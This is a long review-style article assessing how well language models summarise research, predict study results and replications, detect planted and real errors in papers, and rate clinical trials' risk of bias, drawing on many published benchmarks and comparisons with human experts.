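The study's best-known figure, that three models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, is the excess over the 20 original abstracts. Across all the models, telling them to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, although it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 cut those odds by 76%.

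Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). These experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalised more often.

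The test measures wording, which is only a rough guide to whether a summary misleads. In one example, the original conclusion is that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "is associated" and kept the restriction to adults with obesity. This counts as an overgeneralisation, but it would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the original text and did not assess whether the broader statements were warranted. Their rates are therefore probably higher than the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor, as the one about dulaglutide might.

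All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on current ones. The nearest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), compared how laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpret general statements in research. It suggests that models may write overly broad summaries because they interpret such statements more broadly than intended. That could explain how a vague conclusion becomes vaguer, but not the most common change in the 2025 data, where the model dropped the stated limits from a specific result.

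### Predicting results and replications

A model that can tell which findings are true should be able to predict how a study will turn out. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* with BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions, but kept the background and methods the same. The task was to pick the real version.

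The 171 human experts were right 63.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item raised this to 66.2%. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the experts. Rather than asking the models for written answers, Luo and colleagues took each model's choice to be the version with the lower *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Accuracy dropped sharply when the models had only the sentences that differed, so they were also using the background and methods.

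Two features of the design limit how much the 81.4% shows about models' ability to judge validity. Researchers write an abstract after they know the result, so its opening sentences may hint at that result in ways that a plan written before the experiment would not. The test also treats the published result as the right answer, so if a published finding was a fluke, a model was marked correct for predicting it.

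*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated many different respondents, some given the experimental message and others the control version, and the difference between the two groups' answers was the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. For a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of experts. The predicted effects were systematically too large, which the correlation doesn't show because doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged.

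Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, also found that GPT-4 did about as well as people, in this case at predicting the results of a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

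Predicting whether a published finding will replicate comes closer to what an editor wants to know, and machines have done worse at it. In SCORE, one group of people predicted replication outcomes through structured discussion, with a success rate of up to 76%, and another traded in a prediction market, with a success rate of up to 78%. None of the three automated systems in the programme was consistently effective. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that the systems matched the spread of human judgments to some extent but could not separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. Models are much better at reanalysing existing data. In a subset of studies in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), they reached the original conclusion 95% of the time, against 83% for human analysts. However, reaching the same conclusion from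 the same data does not rule out a fluke in that data.

The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not

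Lower is better. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 with their best entry | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replicated, among the fifth of claims rated highest | 4 points more than the lowest fifth | 78% | 61% |
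| Replicated, among the fifth rated lowest | | 33% | 29% |

Before round 2, the teams received the outcomes of round 1 to train on, which may account for much of the improvement. The third round moved to studies of health behaviour, and the forecasts became less reliable. The highest predicted probabilities were well above the actual success rate. With only 41 claims, chance could also have played a part.

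*Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports a median accuracy of 63% in round 2, up from 51% in round 1. That is well below the 76% and 78% for people in SCORE, though the claims and the scoring were not identical. The strongest entries matched some earlier attempts to predict the same claims and beat others. The Center for Open Science notes that language models were one of several permitted methods, so the results describe automated prediction in general and are weak evidence about any one model.

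Before round 3, the organisers at the Center for Open Science wrote that models would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be of practical use, a stricter standard than beating 0.25. The ratings could already help a funder choose which findings to retest first, since in round 3 the top fifth replicated about twice as often as the bottom fifth. But they are too weak to justify a decision about a single paper. A journal that rejected every claim in the bottom fifth would have lost many findings that replicated, and 39% of the claims in the top fifth failed to replicate.

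### Remembered results and typical ones

A model may predict a result correctly because it has already read it. The newest study of simulated participants, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), does not rule this out. GPT-4o acted out three experiments on foreign-policy decisions, with participants who decided alone, discussed as equals or advised a leader. The simulated effects agreed with the human ones in all three individual experiments and had the same direction in five of six group comparisons. But the human results came out in 2022, two years before GPT-4o, and many older papers describe the biases tested, such as taking more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. The group result could also be due to chance, since coin tosses would match at least five of six directions 11% of the time.

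One safeguard is to test a model only on results that appeared after its training data ended. Hewitt and colleagues did this for part of their archive, and the correlations stayed high. Luo and colleagues found that models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier abstracts had had more time to circulate as preprints. This safeguard is weaker when a model can search the web, because it can look up even recent results.

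In another check, Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the model had memorised the abstracts. They compared each abstract's perplexity with how much zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. A passage that is hard to compress but to which the model assigns a high probability has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for models whose training data are known, the ratios of the two measures overlapped heavily between articles inside and outside the training set. The check can therefore detect a famous speech that appears many times in the training data, but apparently not a paper that appears only once.

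The same researchers found stronger evidence by training a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and every BrainBench item. The model still beat the human experts, so memory cannot explain the whole result, at least for neuroscience abstracts. The replication competition used the most direct safeguard by withholding the outcomes until the forecasts were in. Its scores were also the least impressive, though that may be because forecasting replications is harder than picking out a published result.

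A model that has never seen a result can still do well by predicting what usually happens. If 85 of 100 experiments turn out as expected, a program that always predicts the expected result is right 85% of the time and wrong about every surprise. There is some evidence of this unevenness in GPT-4, which reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, according to *The AI interviewer*, citing Cui and colleagues. Interactions are often less reliable in human studies too, so some of the gap may come from errors in the human results GPT-4 was compared with.

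Language models are also uneven at predicting the outcomes of field experiments, which test people in everyday settings. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) studied this in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. *Simulating Public Opinion* puts the models' accuracy at roughly 78% overall, and lower for studies on gender or in non-Western settings. Non-Western settings are probably less common in the training data, so the usual finding in that data is a poorer guide to results there.

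BrainBench scores, too, seem to rest on learned regularities. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models that were trained on scientific text in reverse order and also did very well on the test. They did not need to follow an argument from methods to conclusion in the order a reader would.

The replication competition chose claims that succeed about half the time, so always giving the same answer offers no advantage. For original experiments, testers could ask experts beforehand which outcomes would surprise them and score those cases separately. Surprising cases matter most if forecasts are used to judge papers. Luo and colleagues worry that scientists may drop a study because a model predicts a different result, when the model may have learned an error from the existing literature and the study could have been a breakthrough. A journal that screened submissions by such forecasts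 would reject the same kind of study after the researchers had done the work, even if their methods were sound.

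## Can a model find the error that invalidates a paper?

Many mistakes in papers do not affect the conclusion. If the walking study gave the patients' average age as 61 in the text and 62 in a table, one of the numbers would have to be corrected, but the finding would not change. But the self-selection of the walkers leaves the study's conclusion unsupported. Tests of error detection often mix the two kinds of mistake. The mistakes that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers include "affect" for "effect" and a cross-reference to the wrong figure. A model can score well on such a test and still miss the error that invalidates a paper, or it can find that error and treat it as minor.

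### Errors that authors admitted

In the spring of 2025, leading models did very badly at finding real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 91 errors in 83 papers. The candidates came from a collection of withdrawn preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. The researchers used GPT-4o to discard comments that did not point to a specific place in a paper, or that a reader could verify only with outside material. They then kept only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The authors had corrected 59 of them and retracted their papers over the other 32.

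Of the errors, 37 are in equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated images. Only two concern the setup of an experiment, such as a missing control group, so SPOT provides little evidence about whether models can find flaws like the one in the walking study.

Each model received the text and images of a paper and listed every error it could find, with its location. A listed error counted as a hit if its location matched the recorded one and GPT-4.1 judged that both descriptions referred to the same error. OpenAI's o3 did best. It found 21.1% of the recorded errors (sensitivity), and 6.1% of the errors it listed were hits (precision). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1% of the recorded errors, and none of the other eight models found more than 6%.

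These averages combine very different detection rates for different types of error. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images but hardly any of the errors in equations and proofs. Providing images sometimes made a model worse at finding other errors. On 48 errors that did not depend on a figure, GPT-4.1 found 8% from the text alone and less than 1% when it also had the images, although o3 did better with them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) likewise found that adding figures slightly raised models' review scores and reduced the number of errors they detected.

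SPOT's precision figure is harder to interpret than its sensitivity because Son and colleagues treated their list of errors as complete. A complaint about anything else counted as false, even if it was correct. The scores for o3 imply that it made three or four complaints per paper. Since most papers have only one recorded error, even a perfect reviewer making that many complaints could not have reached a precision much above 30%. After going through some cases with experts, Son and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that models were finding real errors outside the list, but later evidence makes that doubtful.

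### Precision when people check every complaint

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5. One instance of the model lists possible objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid derivations and inconsistent numbers. A second instance removes those it classifies as false and marks those that could change a result or its interpretation. The researchers ran the checker on published AI papers and reviewed all 316 possible mistakes it flagged in 60 of them. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

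If only one known error per paper had counted as correct, as it did for most of SPOT's papers, the same 316 complaints could have scored at most 19%. The scoring method therefore explains much of the gap between 6% and 83%, though probably not all of it, because GPT-5 is a newer model than o3 and the second instance filters out weak complaints. The 83% may also be somewhat too high, because all 60 papers had at least one complaint that the checker rated potentially serious, and the people who confirmed the mistakes also wrote the study.

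Some of the confirmed mistakes were fatal. A proof in a 2020 paper on optimal control uses the ratio between two probability distributions. This ratio does not exist, because one distribution puts all its weight on a single action while the other spreads it evenly over a continuous range. According to the human reviewer, the mistake invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

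Many of the false alarms came from the software that converts a PDF into text. It dropped a square root from one formula, for example, and the checker reported the formula as wrong. Bianchi and colleagues found these conversion errors easy to recognise from the checker's explanations. The checker also objected to a paper that used Z, correctly defined, for a vector of probabilities, probably because other papers usually use Z for something else.

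To measure the checker's sensitivity, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers and ran it three times on each copy. It found 60% of the mistakes on average, with rates ranging from 67% for mistakes in formulas to 54% for wrong cross-references.

These results cover only part of validity, because Bianchi and colleagues told the checker not to comment on experimental design, which they classed as subjective. A checker following that instruction would have passed the walking study as long as its arithmetic was correct.

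### Errors planted to break a claim

Planted errors can also directly target a paper's conclusion. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started with papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. It used a language model to identify a paper's claims and rewrite passages so that a key claim no longer held, then filtered out trivial or superficial edits. This produced 713 paper-error pairs, 448 with errors inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 with errors inserted by GPT-5.

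Each model returned a list of passages, ranked by how likely they were to contain a serious error. The table shows how often the planted error was in the first three passages and in the first ten.

| Model | Error in first 3 passages | Error in first 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
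| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 found only about four in ten of the errors in FLAWS, even with ten guesses, while the checker that Bianchi and colleagues built on the same model found six in ten of the errors they planted. Their errors included miscalculations and wrong citations, which a careful reader can spot without following the argument. FLAWS left out easy edits and made the models choose which passages to put first. Given these differences, the two results conflict less than they seem to, and the FLAWS figure is the better guide to errors that invalidate a claim.

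A referee who read the ten passages GPT-5 ranked highest in each paper would read about 26 passages for each planted error that GPT-5 had located. Reading only the top three would reduce that to about 16, but would miss half of the errors in the top ten.

The models that planted the errors were also among those tested on finding them. GPT-5 might be better at detecting errors like those it generates, or worse because it judges them plausible. GPT-5 still ranked first when Xi and colleagues used a score that adjusts for confounding factors.

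Deleted text seems harder to notice than altered text. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. To notice that something is missing, a reviewer has to know what a complete report would contain. This could be a serious weakness in practice. If the walking study had left out the sentence explaining that patients chose whether to join, the reader would have to ask how the groups were formed. Combining several systems helps because they miss different errors, but it also combines their false alarms.

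### Trial reports with fourteen faults

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 human reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 of them assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. They found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Results varied widely between reviewers, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A reviewer somewhat above average found four or five of the nine, and one somewhat below average found at most one. Short training courses made little difference to how many errors reviewers found.

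The reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how researchers assign patients to treatments. It can undo a trial's main advantage, that the groups are comparable at the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers.

In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint on medRxiv, sometimes cited as Brian et al., in which 15 language models were given the same task. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the weakest model found 53% of the errors and the strongest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, while the human reviewers found 27%. The human figure is a little below the shares of major errors in the 2008 paper, perhaps because it also includes minor errors. The models' average time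 per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

Models may have learned about the errors in the old papers during training, because journals and books have discussed the 2008 experiment for years. Rust's team therefore assembled a second set from randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports a top score of 99%, which according to Geekweek comes from these newer papers. If the models had relied mainly on training data about the old manuscripts, the best score should have been lower on the new ones.

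The second set uses the same types of error, so a model could still have learned which errors to look for from texts about the 2008 experiment. This is less of a problem than remembering the manuscripts, since a good referee also checks every trial for biased randomisation. But the score only measures how well models find well-known types of error, so it doesn't show how well they would find unfamiliar ones.

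Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. They might have accepted wording like their own more readily, which would favour Opus 5.5. But they also gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%, so a bias towards Anthropic's models cannot explain much of the lead over people. The graders may still have been lenient towards text written by any language model, which could be measured by having people grade a sample of the reviews.

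The percentages make the comparison with people look more direct than it is. The *BMJ* reviewers did not know that the papers contained deliberate errors. A reviewer who sees that the randomisation was biased can recommend rejection for that alone and has little reason to list 13 more errors. A model has no such reason to stop, and to find 96% of 14 errors it has to name 13 or 14 in nearly every paper. But stopping early explains only part of the difference. The reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and most of them missed the biased randomisation.

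The computational biologist Heng Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) that the preprint's setup has little in common with typical paper review in the life sciences. Referees there seldom receive a manuscript with 14 standard faults, and more often have to decide whether one unusual experiment supports one claim.

### One planted flaw in a leading journal's paper

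Another test from the same month came closer to that situation, and its results were much worse. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) collected 200 articles published that year by 20 general-science, life-science and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models, two proprietary and two open-weight, reviewed each article both as published and with one planted methodological or statistical flaw specific to its field. The weakest model detected the flaw in 17.0% of the articles and the strongest in 60.5%. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 (75.6%) of their 800 reviews of the unaltered articles.

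The choice of models could explain some of the difference from the Rust preprint. In each study, the best model scored about 43 percentage points higher than the worst, so a few weak models would lower the results considerably. But Hamroun's best model scored only a little higher than the worst of Rust's 15 models. Unless all four of Hamroun's models were weaker than almost all of Rust's, the rest of the difference must come from the tests.

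The type of flaw is the most likely cause. Trials follow a common pattern, so a reviewer can ask the same questions of each one: how the researchers assigned patients, whether they had ethical approval, and how they measured the effect. Finding a flaw specific to cell biology or genomics requires knowing how that field's methods work and fail. Any genuine weaknesses in Hamroun's articles could also draw attention away from the single flaw, so a review with ten sensible comments could look thorough and still miss it.

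The wording of the request can also matter. Xi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Liu and Shah with 13 papers that each contained a deliberate error. GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to review the paper, but did better when asked to look for errors. Hamroun asked for peer-review reports, which usually cover much more than errors, and describes the resulting signal as dependent on framing. The models in the Rust preprint also wrote reviews, so the size of this effect depends on how strongly their instructions directed them to the methods.

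The definition of a hit may have widened the gap further. A general complaint that the randomisation was inadequate can match an entry in an answer key of standard faults, whereas a general complaint about the statistics should not match a specific flaw in one analysis. Many reviews of sound trials probably contain such stock complaints, and some would match a planted error by luck. A tester can correct for this by counting how often the models make the same complaint about clean copies. Hamroun's design allows this correction because it includes two versions of every article.

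The last difference is that the percentages from the Rust preprint are sensitivities, which don't account for false alarms. One of Hamroun's models recommended major revision or rejection for every article, so an editor would learn nothing from its verdicts, however many flaws its reports mentioned.

The two results are therefore compatible. Current models appear to be very good at finding familiar faults in trial reports, but much less dependable at finding a single specialised flaw in an otherwise strong paper. A direct check would run the same models with the same instructions on both sets of papers, with clean copies of each.

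### Does a leading journal's approval prove a paper sound?

Hamroun treats the harsh reviews as evidence of low specificity because the articles had already passed editorial review at leading journals. This assumes the articles were sound, in which case the models were wrong about most of them. If many were flawed, some of the harsh reviews were justified.

Publication is weak evidence on this point. The *BMJ* reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors, so a paper with several could easily have got past two or three such referees. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes Audit Clinical Evidence, an initiative that looks for problems in published trials. According to the initiative's website, its first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity in trials that had been cited by 26 clinical guidelines, 94 systematic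 reviews and 514 articles. These audits show that flawed trials can pass peer review and influence treatment advice, though two audits cannot show how common such trials are.

Bianchi and colleagues estimated how many mistakes papers contain, though only in AI research. They ran their checker on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Given the checker's measured precision, about 3.9 of the 4.66 would be real. If it also misses 40% of mistakes, as it did with planted ones, the true average would be around 6.5. The average number flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices do not fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages.

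Most of these mistakes were minor. The checker marked at least one as potentially substantive in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. Bianchi and colleagues call a mistake substantive if it could change a result, alter the interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader, so these shares do not estimate how many papers are invalid. One paper, for example, gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million.

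Referees may recommend major revision without believing that a paper is invalid, because they want another experiment, a clearer explanation or a more modest conclusion. The 75.6% is therefore best read as a measure of harshness, and the share of those reviews that contain a false accusation could be much lower.

Hamroun also found that, on the same 200 articles, one model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% and another for all of them. At least one of the models must have been wrong about many of the articles, whatever share truly needed serious work.

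### Telling fatal errors from minor ones

After finding a mistake, a reviewer still has to judge how it affects the paper's conclusion. Of the 263 mistakes that people confirmed in the study by Bianchi and colleagues, the human reviewers considered 86 substantive and the checker 76, with 62 in common. The checker therefore underrated 24 mistakes that people considered substantive and rated 14 others substantive when people did not. One of the 24 was a false statement about matrices in a corollary, which the checker described correctly but labelled as minor. People also disagreed with one another about such labels, so some of these cases have no clear right answer.

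Гоменюк points out that a fault in the report is not always a fault in the research. For example, a paper may describe the randomisation badly even though the researchers carried it out well. A correction would then be enough, but if the description is accurate, the trial may be worthless. Readers often can't tell which is true from the manuscript alone, so someone has to ask the authors or check the trial's records.

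Numerical scores seem especially poor at reflecting errors in a paper. *PaperAnchor* (2026) altered five numbers in the text of papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper, and gave the papers to three AI reviewers, Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. More than nine in ten reviews from each model quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the scores fell only a little. A single wrong number had almost no effect on the scores. *PaperAnchor* concludes that the models detect the errors but fail to act on them. That is probably true of some reviews, but the count includes values quoted in a review's summary, where a model may just be repeating a number without having detected the error.

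Removing the experiments and all the tables is a cruder alteration that avoids this ambiguity. Opus then lowered its score by about 6 points and Sonnet by about 2.5, while Haiku's score did not change. These papers no longer contained the evidence for their claims, so a score that tracked validity should have fallen much further. *PaperAnchor* warns about automatic writing systems that keep a revision only when an AI reviewer's score goes up, because such a system could keep a version with wrong numbers. An editor who sorted submissions by score would have the same problem, and would do better to read the reviewers' specific complaints and check those that affect the paper's conclusion.

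## Can a model rate the quality of a study as trained appraisers do?

A team that pools medical trials in a systematic review has to decide how far to trust each one. Two trained people usually fill in the same structured form separately, rather than giving the trial a single mark, and then settle their differences. The form depends on what they are judging.

| Tool | Applies to | What appraisers judge |
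|---|---|---|
| RoB 2 | A result of a randomised trial | How far bias could have distorted the result |
| ROBINS-I | A result of a non-randomised study of a treatment | The same, including whether the groups differed from the start |
| CONSORT | The written report of a randomised trial | Whether the authors reported what a reader needs to know |
| GRADE | All the studies of one outcome together | How certain the combined finding is |

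CONSORT covers only reporting, so a trial that fully describes a poor method can still do well on it. GRADE uses risk-of-bias ratings as one input. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that rates too many trials as high risk could lower the certainty of the pooled evidence and so affect treatment recommendations.

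### One trial in one domain

RoB 2 has five domains: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. In each domain, appraisers answer signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". A chart converts the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

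Suppose researchers repeat the walking study as a randomised trial and report only that they assigned patients "using a computer-generated list". The randomisation domain has three questions. The first is whether the sequence was random, and the answer is yes. The second is whether the researchers concealed the sequence until each patient had joined. The report gives no information on this, which matters because staff who knew that the next place was in the walking group might have held back a frail patient. The third is whether the groups differed at the start in a way that suggests a problem, and the answer is no.

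The rating therefore depends on the second question, and three appraisers can follow the chart correctly yet reach different ratings. One answers "no information" and reaches "some concerns". Another assumes that a large hospital would have concealed the list, answers "probably yes" and reaches "low risk". A third thinks that authors who concealed the list would have said so, answers "probably no" and reaches "high risk".

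Raters also disagree in this way about real trials. Gandhi and colleagues took 50 trials from 50 published reviews and compared the ratings given by the review authors, a panel of three people who had not seen those ratings, and OpenAI's model o3. For four trials, the review authors rated the randomisation as "low risk", the panel rated it as "some concerns", and o3 rated it as "high risk".

Combining the domain ratings also takes judgment. The overall rating is normally that of the worst domain, but several milder concerns can add up to high risk. In the systematic review *Efficacy of Ultrasound-Guided Pectointercostal Fascial Block Versus Control and Alternative Regional Techniques* (2026), the reviewers rated trials as high risk if they had concerns in three or more domains and decided case by case if they had concerns in two.

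### How closely models match published ratings

In their test, Gandhi and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. The median kappa across the five domains and the overall rating was 0.33 between o3 and the panel, 0.14 between o3 and the review authors, and 0.28 between the panel and the review authors. On the overall rating alone, the panel agreed more with the review authors (0.36) than with o3 (0.23).

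The panel rated 11 of the 50 trials as high risk. The model, o3, flagged five of these (sensitivity 0.46) and 12 of the other 39 (specificity 0.69). Only 29% of its flags therefore matched the panel's, compared with 22% expected from random flagging. The review authors also flagged five of the 11, but only one other trial. In three of the six high-risk trials that o3 missed, the panel had found no single domain at high risk and had based its rating on combined concerns across three or four domains.

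o3 may have been stricter than necessary because it was instructed to judge only what the article reported. The panel also consulted trial registries, where researchers record their plans in advance.

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, found even lower agreement in a preregistered test of four models from early 2025. On 100 trials, the models' overall RoB 2 ratings had a kappa of 0.06 to 0.13 with the published ratings. On another 100 trials rated with RoB 1, the tool's simpler predecessor, kappa was 0.27 to 0.39. *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024), which reported an early favourable result, also used the older tool, in a modified version.

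Newer models have done better on RoB 2. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias* (Nagao and Kawakita, 2026) tested models on 180 trials from reviews in an obstetrics journal. ChatGPT-5 matched 60% to 62% of the published overall ratings, against 45% for ChatGPT-4o and 43% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three were weak on selective reporting, probably because they could not compare the articles with trial registries. The best agreement comes from *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026), which used 97 trials from a single Cochrane review of mental health programmes.

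| Test | Model | Trials | Kappa with the published overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues | o3 | 100 | 0.06 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | 50 | 0.14 |
| Nagao and Kawakita | ChatGPT-5 | 180 | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| Liang and colleagues | o3-mini | 97 | 0.44 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 97 | 0.78 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because Gandhi's and Liang's teams gave partial credit for near misses and Nyrhi's did not. Still, o3-mini, a smaller and slightly older relative of o3, did much better in Liang's test than o3 did in the other two, so the choice of trials and the set-up must explain a good part of the high scores. The trials in one review resemble each other, and the same team rated them by the same conventions. When Liang and colleagues merged the rating categories into two, even GPT-3.5 matched 97% of the overall ratings, which also suggests that these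 trials were easy to sort.

They then checked whether the trial reports supported the models' answers. Software retrieved five passages for each answer, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported it. The passages supported about 64% of GPT-5's own answers. The true share is probably higher, since retrieving more passages raised it, and an answer such as "the report gives no information on concealment" can be right without a supporting passage. But a reviewer checking GPT-5's ratings would often have had no clear passage to start from.

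Favourable results in this field also need some caution because few researchers report basic safeguards. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), examined 440 tests of models on systematic-review tasks. For 99.8% of the tests, the researchers who ran them did not report fixing the test set before they began adjusting the prompt. Researchers who skipped that step may have tuned the prompt to the test answers.

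OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all the models in the table and the two older ones that Nagao and Kawakita tested. Even a recent paper may cover old models. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) came out in September 2026, but its RoB 2 test was run in the winter of 2024–25. In the study by Rust's team, Claude Opus 5.5 did best at finding planted faults, but nobody seems to have tested it on RoB 2 yet. It might well do better than o3, but its success with planted faults may not carry over, because a planted fault has a definite answer, unlike the question about the hidden list in the walking trial.

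### What agreement can show when raters disagree

Trained people agree poorly on RoB 2. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Minozzi and others in which experienced reviewers had a kappa of 0.16 on the overall rating and 0.04 on departures from the intended treatment. Nyrhi and colleagues give 0.15 to 0.20 as typical. But agreement depends on the raters and their preparation. Members of Gandhi's panel reached 0.56 with one another, and Minozzi's group later found that specific instructions improved reliability. Raters also disagree less on the simpler RoB 1. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two experienced raters agreed on 149 of 161 judgments.

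These disagreements limit any model's measured accuracy. If the published ratings were wrong for 30% of trials, a perfect judge would match only 70% of them. The choice of human raters also changes the result. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared models' RoB 2 ratings with two sets of human ratings of the same trials. The models' average accuracy was 65% against the Cochrane reviews and 74% against the researchers' own reviewers.

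Low agreement with one panel therefore does not show whether the model, the panel or both are wrong. In Gandhi's test, o3 was stricter than the panel, but the panel was also stricter than the review authors, who may have had an incentive to trust the trials they were pooling. To settle such disputes, researchers could check the contested ratings against trial records and test whose high-risk ratings better identify trials that exaggerate a treatment's benefit. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* notes that trials with inadequate randomisation or concealment may exaggerate benefits.

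Another approach avoids the problem by comparing a model's ratings with its own answers. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer the signalling questions and rate the domains for 626 RoB 2 assessments. Software then derived the ratings implied by each model's answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten, 88% of the domain ratings matched the implied ones, but only 45% of the assessments were consistent throughout. Most of that drop comes from one domain, departures from the intended treatment, where 58% of the ratings matched. Multiplying the match rates for the other four domains gives about 81%, compared with the 45% for whole assessments.

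This matters in practice because reviewers already use the model. In *Impact of nutritional factors on the pharmacokinetics of ADHD medication* (2026), one person and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the studies separately, and the person then rechecked the ratings that differed. Using software to work out the ratings from the models' answers raised accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. But the answers themselves can still be wrong, and the software cannot make the exceptions that RoB 2 leaves to an appraiser's judgment.

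### Studies without randomisation

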